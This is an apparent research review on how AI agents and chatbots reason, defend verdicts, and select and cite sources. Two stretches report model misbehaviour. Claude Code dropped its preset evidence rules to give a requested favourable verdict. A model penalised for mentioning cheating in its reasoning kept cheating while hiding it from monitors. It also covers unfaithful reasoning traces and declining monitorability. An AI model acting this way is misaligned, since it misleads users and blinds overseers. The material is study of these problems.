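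Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated the estimates from the conclusions that agents drew from them. They tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each analysed the data 20 times under each of three instructions. The table shows how many runs supported the hypothesis:

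| Instruction | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| The analyst believes the hypothesis and favours tougher immigration laws | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Choose the defensible results that best fit the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its verdicts. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% under the neutral instruction to 26.0% under the last instruction, and the difference could be due to chance.

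The difference was in how Claude Code got from the estimates to a verdict. In half its conclusions under the neutral instruction, Claude Code quoted a rule set in advance, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and significant. Under the last instruction, it did so in only two of 20. Without a rule, it could treat a few favourable estimates as enough. A reader who saw only the conclusion would think the evidence had become stronger, when Claude Code had lowered its standard of proof.

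The user had asked for favourable results, so Claude Code was partly following instructions. Codex received the same instruction and mostly kept its verdict, so such compliance isn't inevitable. An agent could also follow the instruction honestly by presenting the most favourable result and saying that most of the others don't support the hypothesis.

### Mapping the choices in advance

Gao and Xiao propose running all the defensible analyses instead of relying on one. One agent lists the choices a published study could have made, and another judges which are valid before anyone sees an estimate. A third runs the valid combinations, and a fourth checks the work. The agents produced 1,755 estimates for ten published studies. The original result usually kept its direction but often lost its statistical significance.

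This shows readers how much a conclusion depends on choices they can't see, and it costs only tens of dollars per paper. The list of choices may still be incomplete. Bertran and colleagues sorted their agents' decisions into fixed categories, and according to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered didn't fit, including one decision that changed a conclusion.

The result also depends on which analyses the second agent accepts as valid. In three of the ten studies, it rejected the authors' main choice. The rejection may expose a mistake, but if the agent is wrong, every later calculation will leave out a legitimate analysis. Gao and Xiao have people review the setup and decide what any sensitivity means. A reader who disputes the conclusion would also need to see which analyses the agent excluded and why.

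## Argumentation schemes applied to model reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model can defend its verdict on a moral dilemma even when thoughtful people disagree and nobody can mark the verdict right or wrong. Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models this way on 200 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas, using the critical questions from Walton's argumentation schemes.

### Cross-examining a model

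For each dilemma, the researchers collected the reasoning a model wrote before its verdict and the justification it then gave the reader. Each text went through the same steps:

1. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the scheme that best described the text, usually from a list of 13 that suit moral argument.
2. The judge reworded that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model under test answered them.
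4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately scored each answer from 1 to 3 on whether its claims were acceptable, whether they were relevant, and whether they gave sufficient grounds. They also scored the defence as a whole.

A defence failed if it received the lowest score on any of these criteria. When the two judges disagreed about whether a defence had failed, a person decided.

In an invented dilemma, a parent asks a school canteen manager whether diet cola is safe. The manager knows of weak studies linking such drinks to liver cancer, but suspects that mentioning them will send the child back to sugary cola. Should the manager mention the studies?

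Suppose the model reasons that the parent has a right to know and that honesty matters more than steering the child's diet, because the parent will otherwise read about the studies and stop trusting the canteen. The judge would probably classify this as value-based practical reasoning, but the justification is an argument from consequences. The judge therefore asks how likely the loss of trust is, what evidence supports that prediction, and whether speaking up could also do harm.

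If the model answers, "That might not happen, and perhaps it depends on the parent," the answer is acceptable and relevant but gives the justification little support. A judge could score it 3 for acceptability, 3 for relevance and 1 for support, and the defence would fail. A better answer would be that newspapers widely reported WHO's 2023 assessments, though the model would still have to address the sugary cola.

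### Where the defences failed

Each judge scored 3,389 defences, which makes 6,778 scorings in all, and 18.2% of them were failures.

| Model | Failures (%) | Same scheme in reasoning and justification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3 | 78.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 79.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3 | 77.0 |
| Mistral Large | 12.8 | 66.5 |
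| Llama 3.3 | 50.6 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8 | 62.5 |

The answers were almost always relevant, and most failures were due to insufficient grounds. Defences with weak grounds were about as long as those with strong grounds, but they contained words like "might" and "perhaps" 13.4 times per 1,000 words, compared with 8.8 for the rest. The models tended to weaken a claim under questioning and rarely contradicted themselves.

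Value-based practical reasoning accounted for about 72% of the reasoning texts and 67% of the justifications. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning texts to 16% of the justifications. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that this share rose because consequences are easier to defend in a short text. Someone who read only the justifications would therefore overestimate how much the models' reasoning had relied on outcomes.

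Every model with readable reasoning switched schemes between the two texts in at least 20% of dilemmas. Some of these switches may be classification errors, since a single judge made every classification and the boundaries between schemes are unclear. Random errors probably don't explain the doubling of arguments from consequences, because they should affect both kinds of text.

The models also defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications. This may be because they were given both texts when defending their reasoning, but only the justification when defending their justifications.

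### Are the judges measuring good reasoning?

The two judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed. If each judged that about 18% of defences had failed, they would agree about 70% of the time by chance, which puts kappa at roughly 0.65. That is decent agreement, but less impressive than 89.6% sounds.

Both judges were also among the models tested, and they finished first and last. Favouritism doesn't seem to explain this. The judges disagreed on only 0.5% of GPT-5.4's defences, and GPT-5.4 marked Claude's defences as insufficient about as often as Claude did. However, they disagreed on 29% of Claude's defences, so they often marked different ones as insufficient. Llama did poorly partly because its replies often didn't follow the required layout, and the software then treated the whole reply as reasoning.

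More seriously, the scoring penalises qualifications even when they are warranted. In the canteen example, the model has no information about whether the parent will hear about the studies, so its qualification is accurate. A model that overstated the likelihood might score higher. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate justified concessions from evasive ones. Claude's 54.8% is therefore stronger evidence of hedging than of bad reasoning, and training a model to lower this figure could make it overconfident about contested claims.

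### Reasons that may not be causes

Even an excellent defence doesn't show why the model reached its verdict. The wording of the dilemma might have influenced the verdict, and the reasons might have come afterwards. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test of whether reasoning traces faithfully disclose such influences, in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its trace acknowledged using the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). A trace that left out the hint could still contain good reasons and pass every critical question.

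Outsiders often can't read a model's reasoning trace. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, so Henselmans and colleagues could compare argumentation schemes in only eight models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had the companies' summaries, which may not match the original reasoning.

Newer models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best result. Choosing a side in the canteen dilemma probably takes less work than solving such problems, so the model could reach a verdict before it writes any reasons. The test shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how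 often it happens.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a weakening in several of the properties that let people oversee models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) expects reasoning traces to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable, though this forecast rests on two measures that the study calls imperfect.

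Traces are still worth reading. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment that Naru News describes, a monitor given only a model's actions caught 60% of cases of one kind of cheating, while a monitor also given the trace caught 95%. But when researchers penalised another model for traces that mentioned cheating, it still cheated, though less often, and its traces stopped mentioning it. Rewarding models for traces that survive critical questions might similarly produce better arguments that reveal no more about the verdict.

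### Asking useful questions

Henselmans and colleagues had people settle disputed scores, but they report no similar check of the judge's questions. Good critical questions are hard to write. For *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) collected 4,976 questions about 220 passages of real argument, mostly from US election debates and an online discussion of airline rules. Some questions followed Walton's templates, and a language model wrote the others. Journalists and fact-checkers judged 61% of them useful, meaning the answer could challenge an argument in the passage.

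They rejected questions that misread the argument, introduced new concepts, could apply to any text, or only tested reading comprehension. For the argument that aspartame is safe because JECFA says so, "Which organisations run JECFA?" would only test comprehension, while "Does the verdict hold for a child who drinks four cans a day?" would be useful.

Eleven models then wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. On average, 57% of the questions from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were useful, compared with 42% from the worst, a small DeepSeek model. These scores are probably a little low, because the automatic marking counted any question that matched none of the labelled ones as not useful. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

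Half the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. Claude relied on a similar template but was better at choosing which claim to question. Asking for evidence is legitimate, but a model can do it without noticing anything wrong with the argument.

Models were even worse at recognising useful questions. Given only the guidelines, they agreed with the human labels barely more than chance would predict (kappa of at most 0.1). *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty with a system that won a competition based on this benchmark. In the basic design, Llama 3.1 8B writes eight questions, four with the relevant schemes in its instructions and four without, and Gemma 2 9B picks the best three.

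On the competition's training passages, 59.3% of Gemma's picks were useful, compared with 55.9% for random picks and 93.5% for a perfect selector. Llama's questions therefore nearly always included three useful ones, but Gemma was only slightly better than chance at picking them. The team also entered versions that used GPT-4o. The team's best entry scored 67.6 after the organisers marked the unmatched questions by hand, so that score isn't directly comparable with Claude's 57%.

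Argumentation schemes helped most by adding variety. In one comparison, adding schemes to the instructions lowered the share of useful questions from 57.7% to 56.5%, but combining questions written with and without schemes raised it to 62.4%.

### Computing the answer from the arguments

A model's stated reasons may not have produced its answer. One remedy is to calculate the answer from the reasons. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with three copies of a model that act as experts. Each expert proposes an answer, and the experts then argue for and against the proposals. A coordinating model gives each argument a starting score between 0 and 1, and a formula adjusts the scores.

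In the default version, suppose an argument has starting score b, one supporter of strength s and one attacker of strength a. Its final score is

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least a, and b − b(a − s) otherwise

A missing supporter or attacker counts as 0. Take four invented scores:

- Answer: diet cola within the daily limit doesn't cause cancer (0.5).
- Support: the gut breaks aspartame down completely (0.7).
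- Attack: studies link sweetened drinks to liver cancer (0.6).
- Reply to the attack: those studies can't rule out chance (0.5).

The reply cuts the attack from 0.6 to 0.3, and the answer's score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.70. Without the reply, the score would be 0.55, so the reply adds 0.15. ARGORA deletes links one at a time in this way to find the arguments that mattered most. It chooses the answer with the highest final score.

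Unlike a reasoning trace, this calculation determines the answer. But if the coordinating model had scored the support at 0.4 instead of 0.7, the answer would also have dropped to 0.55, and the graph doesn't show which score is right.

Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with GPT-4o-mini. The table compares it with the best of four simpler methods, each of which used one of two prompts and took either a single answer or a majority vote of three.

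| Test | Questions | Best simpler method (%) | ARGORA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 500 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 500 | 61.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 500 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| MuSR, object placement | 256 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 250 | 54.8 | 56.4 |

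The gain on TruthfulQA is large, but the gain on MMLU-Pro is nine questions out of 500 and could be chance. On six of the seven tests, when the experts disagreed, the graph corrected more wrong answers than it introduced.

Jin and colleagues also gave ARGORA a fabricated report of a ransomware attack. Three copies of the small model Qwen3-14B spotted the inconsistencies, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much larger GPT-OSS 120B accepted the report as genuine. A test with only one report can't show whether ARGORA would also have called a genuine report fake.

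The graph does not always determine ARGORA's answer. A separate judge also rates the proposed answers, without access to the graph. If the judge rates a different answer highest with enough confidence, ARGORA can delete a link in the graph so that it produces the judge's answer. In those cases, the edited graph justifies an answer that the judge had already picked. In the default version, this step changed accuracy by at most about half a point on any test.

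Jin and colleagues describe two related systems, ArgLLM and ArgRAG. ArgLLM builds a graph of arguments for and against a single claim. ArgRAG builds its graph from retrieved documents, which is closer to what a search tool would need for the aspartame question. The calculation in any such system can't include an objection that the model never wrote, and several copies of one model may all miss the same objection. ARGORA discards arguments that closely resemble earlier ones, which limits double counting but may also remove independent evidence.

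### When a user objects

In ordinary use, users ask the critical questions, often bluntly. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history. They then disputed each answer with scripted challenges such as "That's baseless" and "You're not qualified to advise on this", and collected 32,340 replies.

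The models kept their original claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. They apologised in about a third of replies but left the claim unchanged in 58.7% of those replies, so a user could easily mistake an apology for a correction.

Models were usually right to keep their answers to factual questions, where about 96% of first answers were correct and the challenges contained no counter-evidence. But a model asked for the grounds of its claim should supply them, because it made the claim. When the challenge was about evidence, models kept their advice 9.4 percentage points more often than usual. Yet across all challenges, 55.9% of replies supported the model's position with reasoning and only 12.0% named a source. The rest gave no support or appealed vaguely to experts.

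Someone who disputes an answer about aspartame can follow the reason "the gut breaks it down completely" but can't easily check it, whereas they can look up "JECFA's 2023 evaluation." Grok 4.1 named sources 50 points more often than the average model. However, the models had no search tools, so they cited from memory. Alnasser and colleagues also recorded only whether a reply named a source, not whether that source supported the claim.

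The models also differed in how often they dropped a disputed claim. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. When users disputed health advice, 57.3% of replies deferred to an outside authority, often by recommending a doctor. For political advice the figure was 14.3%, perhaps because there is no obvious professional to recommend.

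## Which sources search agents and chatbots select

A chatbot that searches the web usually passes over most of the results before it answers. Users rarely see what it left out, so they can object only to what the answer contains. *Source Preference in the Wild* examines this selection with live searches for products, hotels and academic papers. Favouritism towards particular sites is easier to detect in such searches, because it is easier to check whether a hotel meets a request than whether a claim about aspartame is true.

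### Matching real search results

The researchers gave 12 models 1,500 requests for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for papers. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and several from the Qwen and Llama families, but none of the strongest current ones. For each request, the model wrote a query and received up to ten results, each with a title, a short extract and a web address. It could select any number of results or search again, but it couldn't open the pages.

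Counting how often a model selects each site would be misleading, because some sites offer better items or appear higher in the list. The researchers controlled for both:

1. A separate model, which saw no source names, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. It agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.
2. The researchers paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements.
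3. They showed each list several times, rotating it so that every result appeared once in every position. They then compared the two results in a pair when each was in the same position.

In each comparison, the model selects only the first result, selects only the second, or treats them alike by selecting both or neither.

### The preference score

A simple average of these outcomes would depend on a site's rivals. A shop that mostly competes with Facebook posts would look stronger than one that mostly competes with Amazon. The researchers therefore used a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings and estimates the strength of every site from all the comparisons at once. If w is a site's strength and the average site has a strength of 1, the preference score is

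(w − 1) / (w + 1 + ν√w)

where ν reflects how often the model treats two results alike. Suppose w is 4 and ν is 7.5, which makes the bottom of the fraction 20. Against an average site, the model would select only this site's result in 4/20 of comparisons (20%) and only the other site's in 1/20 (5%). It would treat them alike in the remaining 75%. The score is the difference between 20% and 5%, or 15 percentage points.

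These are the scores of some common sites, in percentage points:

| Site | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −6 | +16 | +6 | +27 | +26 |
| Walmart | +11 | +24 | +11 | +25 | +20 |
| eBay | −18 | +23 | +12 | −1 | +1 |
| Booking.com | +11 | +15 | +6 | +10 | +21 |
| Expedia | −5 | −9 | −6 | −21 | −18 |
| ACL Anthology (research papers) | +47 | +42 | +38 | +24 | +38 |
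| Medium (blogs) | −24 | −23 | −26 | −11 | −24 |

The researchers call a site preferred if its rating is significantly above the average, avoided if it is significantly below, and neutral otherwise. Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three kinds of search, and these were mostly the same sites across models. Among the four most common sites in each kind of search, only Amazon and eBay were preferred by some models and avoided by another, GPT-5.4-nano. Someone who repeats a search with a second chatbot may therefore get much the same sites.

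Some of these preferences make sense. Among the 20 most common sites in the product searches, the ones most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. A shopper usually can't buy a rug from a video, even if its description mentions the right size and colour. Preferences between similar businesses are harder to explain this way. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

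### When the preferred site has the worse item

To see how much these preferences matter, the researchers paired results that met the same requirements, except for one that only the better result met. They counted the comparisons in which a model selected exactly one of the two.

| Worse result's site | Better result's site | Model selects the worse result (median, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68 |
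| Neutral | Neutral | 19 |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2 |

If the site made no difference, the first and last figures would be about the same. The first figure varied between models, from 54% to 97% for products and from 48% to 70% for papers, but the three rates fell in the same order wherever the researchers could calculate all of them. In each kind of search, most models were more likely to reject a better result because it came from a dispreferred site than to accept a worse one because it came from a preferred site.

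The 68% covers only pairs of a preferred and a dispreferred site, and it leaves out every comparison in which a model selected both results or neither, so it doesn't mean that agents choose badly in two-thirds of searches. It also counts a model as wrong for choosing a shop's listing that misses one requirement over a YouTube video that misses none, though many shoppers would want the model to choose the listing. The figure therefore probably reflects both favouritism and reasonable judgments about which kind of page is useful.

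### Hiding and swapping the address

Preferred sites may also write clearer descriptions, so the researchers tested whether the name itself had an effect. They removed the web addresses from the saved result lists and replaced site names in the text with "the website". Restoring this information raised the scores of preferred sites by an average of 5.8 points and lowered those of dispreferred sites by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models in this test, the address alone accounted for over 80% of the change.

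They then took pairs of results that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from a disfavored site, and swapped their addresses. Laboratory studies swap labels in the same way, but this test used real search results. The model had to choose one result from each pair, and the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

In all three kinds of search, all 12 models chose the same text more often when it appeared under the preferred address, although a few of the hotel differences could be due to chance. The effect was largest for products, at 19 to 65 percentage points. It was 3 to 24 points for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers. Llama 4 Maverick chose a product 82% of the time under the preferred address and 18% under the dispreferred one.

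This test shows that better descriptions can't fully explain the preferences. Some of the preferences may still be justified, because an address can carry useful information. For example, "youtube.com" suggests a video even when the text below it was copied from a shop.

### How a shortcut can arise in training

A model can learn to prefer a site without being rewarded for choosing that site. The researchers trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products in which one product met exactly one more requirement than the other. They assigned each product to one of two invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and controlled how often the better product came from the first. The training rewarded the model for choosing the better product, whichever shop it came from.

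After training, the models chose between products that met the same requirements. They chose the first shop's product about 50% of the time if that shop had supplied the better product in half the training pairs, 70% to 75% of the time if it had done so in 80% of the pairs, and 25% to 29% of the time if it had done so in 20%.

The models had correctly learned that some shops usually have the better product. Such a shop deserves some extra trust when a description leaves a question open, but relying on the shop's record instead of checking the product is harmful.

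Commercial models' preferences for certain sites may have a similar origin. Among the 20 most common sites for each model, sites whose results met more requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.78 for products, 0.60 for hotels and 0.68 for papers. These correlations don't establish what the models saw in training.

Training can also weaken an existing preference. Before the experiment, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of comparisons between equally good products. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they chose it in 18% to 25%, which is a bias against Amazon.

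### When the price is missing

One request was for a baby-blue *Star Wars* shirt under $50. Neither of two results gave a price. A model chose the one from Walmart because of "typical Walmart pricing", a sensible guess that it used in place of an actual price.

The researchers tried three ways of reducing such guesses. They added the same suitable price to both products, told the model that the address had no relation to the price, or told it that the dispreferred shop usually sold cheap products. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred shop:

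| Model | Nothing added (%) | Same price added (%) | Told address is irrelevant (%) | Told other shop is cheap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7 | 88.6 | 96.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9 | 66.2 | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 73.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6 | 59.3 | 87.5 | 75.8 |

Adding the price helped every model, though some only slightly. Telling models to disregard the address had almost no effect, as Khan and colleagues also found when they told models to ignore news outlets' reputations. The last instruction had the largest effect in three of the five models, but it may be false, and whoever writes it has to know which shop the model avoids. An agent that could open the pages would do better to look up the price.

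### Partisan sites that look like local news

News and politics are closer to the aspartame question, because their sources make disputed claims and often have a stake in them. Researchers mostly study these subjects by auditing finished products.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with questions about the 2026 US elections. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that present themselves as local news. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 13 answers (7.7%), a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

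| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site (%) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8 |
| Copilot | 54.2 |
| Perplexity | 54.2 |
| Claude | 50.0 |
| Gemini | 41.7 |
| Meta AI | 37.5 |
| Grok | 29.2 |

These percentages correspond to 24 answers per chatbot, so Copilot and Claude differ by only one answer. ChatGPT and Grok differ by ten, which is harder to attribute to chance. The prompts involved particular partisan sites, so 48.2% is not an estimate of the rate for election questions in general.

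The Alaska Independent belongs to a group called American Independent Media, and the Republican-aligned organisation One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. A reader could easily miss these political connections because neither site's name reveals them. The Juneau Independent, a local outlet that reported on both sites, had to explain that it has nothing to do with The Alaska Independent. A chatbot that names either site has technically given its source, but the reader still doesn't know about the political connection, which is the fact most relevant to judging the site.

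Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in the period, which could explain the gap without political bias in the chatbots. If they had published three times as many relevant articles, a chatbot that selected articles at random would show roughly the same ratio.

NewsGuard also benefits commercially from evidence that chatbots choose sources badly, because it charges $4.95 a month for a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. That is a reason to examine how NewsGuard chose the sites and prompts, but it isn't evidence that the counts are wrong.

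A later test by the US broadcaster NPR gives the finding some support. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT used such sites in its answers about House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. A different company, VisionHeight, had identified the network, and NPR couldn't find out who ran it.

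NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, as the candidate with the most detailed published plan, and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. If a chatbot ranks candidates by how much detail it finds, supporters can raise a candidate's ranking just by publishing more. The 16 stories also aren't independent evidence, since they all come from one site.

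### Foreign propaganda

Chatbots did better with false claims from foreign governments. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard chose the stories and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026, they put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

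After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. Every chatbot that was asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery rejected the premise, and so did the AI summary at the top of Google's results. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse the premise or sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion.

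NPR compared how often chatbots and search engines failed to challenge a false story. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. This test was lenient because one link that didn't do so was enough to pass, whether or not anyone would click on it. The chatbots still failed less often, but the search engines included Russia's Yandex, which may have raised their average failure rate.

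AI summaries on search pages failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context.

AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search results linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage over the search engines doesn't seem to come from choosing better sources. It may come from how the chatbots used those sources. For example, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. Someone applying Walton's questions about trustworthiness and evidence would make the same kind of check.

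Other answers put the warning where readers might miss it. Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end.

State-aligned sources also appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. They may have misled Claude, or they may just be more common in searches about obscure stories that nobody has debunked. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) calls a topic with little authoritative information a data void, and points out that propagandists target such topics. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce.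 He and others found that models' answers may improve greatly once fact-checks enter the training data.

The volume of propaganda could also matter, because repetition strongly affected models in the laboratory. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the pro-Russian Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims. If every article carried one of those claims, each claim would have appeared in an average of more than 17,000 articles.

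It is hard to tell whether chatbots have improved. In July 2024, NewsGuard found that ten leading models repeated stories from a Russian operation 31.75% of the time and failed to recognise fronts such as the "Boston Times", according to Lawfare. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that models still sometimes confused established publications with Russian imitations. The failure rates from NewsGuard's regular audits and the 2026 test with NPR aren't comparable, because only the audits include prompts written as a propagandist might write them.

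### A 90% failure rate

Forum AI, which develops the NewsBench benchmark, ran a much larger audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that experts judged 12,542 responses to 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, health and other subjects. It concludes that 90% of answers about the US midterm elections had a material flaw.

That figure includes any answer that contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards a party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers had at least one factual error. More than half of the answers must therefore have been included only because of their political lean or sources. People often disagree about whether an answer leans towards a party, so the 36% is easier to interpret than the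 90%.

### Why a citation isn't a preference

A chatbot can cite a page it found by searching only if the search returned it. For a site that a chatbot finds this way,

share of answers citing the site = share of searches that return it × share of those in which the model cites it

Suppose one chatbot cites a partisan site in 30% of its answers and another in 10%. If the first chatbot's search returns the site for 60% of questions and the second's for 20%, both cite it half the time it appears in their results, so the whole difference comes from the search. An auditor who sees only the answers can't tell this case from one in which both chatbots receive the same results but select the site at different rates.

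NPR's comparison of ChatGPT and Google does not show whether Google's ranking kept the imitation news sites from reaching its models, or whether the models received them and left them out.

Publishers also affect what a search can return. Some block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, while others license their articles to those companies. A partisan group that wants to influence voters has a strong incentive to keep its site free and open. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* says that chatbots cite syndicated or AI-summarised copies of articles instead of the originals. But if the publisher has blocked the crawler, a copy may be the only version the chatbot can read.

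A licensing deal could have the opposite effect by making a publisher's articles easier to retrieve or requiring the chatbot to display links to them. A publisher might then appear often because of its contract rather than the model's assessment of its journalism.

Companies can also change the product. CyberScoop reported that between two rounds of a study of election answers, Google's AI in incognito mode began giving only links instead of written summaries. A researcher who compared the two rounds without noticing this change might conclude that the model had become more cautious about elections.

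In a Washington University in St. Louis study described by NPR, the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Google replied that a summary may draw on several pages and background searches. If so, a count of citations leaves out some of the sources that shaped the answer.

Separating these causes requires a record of what the model received. *Source Preference in the Wild* used one to replay the same results with the addresses hidden or swapped. But it used a single search service, Tavily, and agents that read only extracts, so its scores can't explain ChatGPT's citations. The companies could run the same test on their own products, since they can log the search results their models receive.

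The remedy for one-sided citations depends on their cause. Suppose a chatbot answering the aspartame question cites the sweetener industry's association and never mentions IARC. If the search returned both pages, better training or a note about the association's interests might help. If IARC's page never reached the model, neither would fix the omission, and the company would have to change the search.
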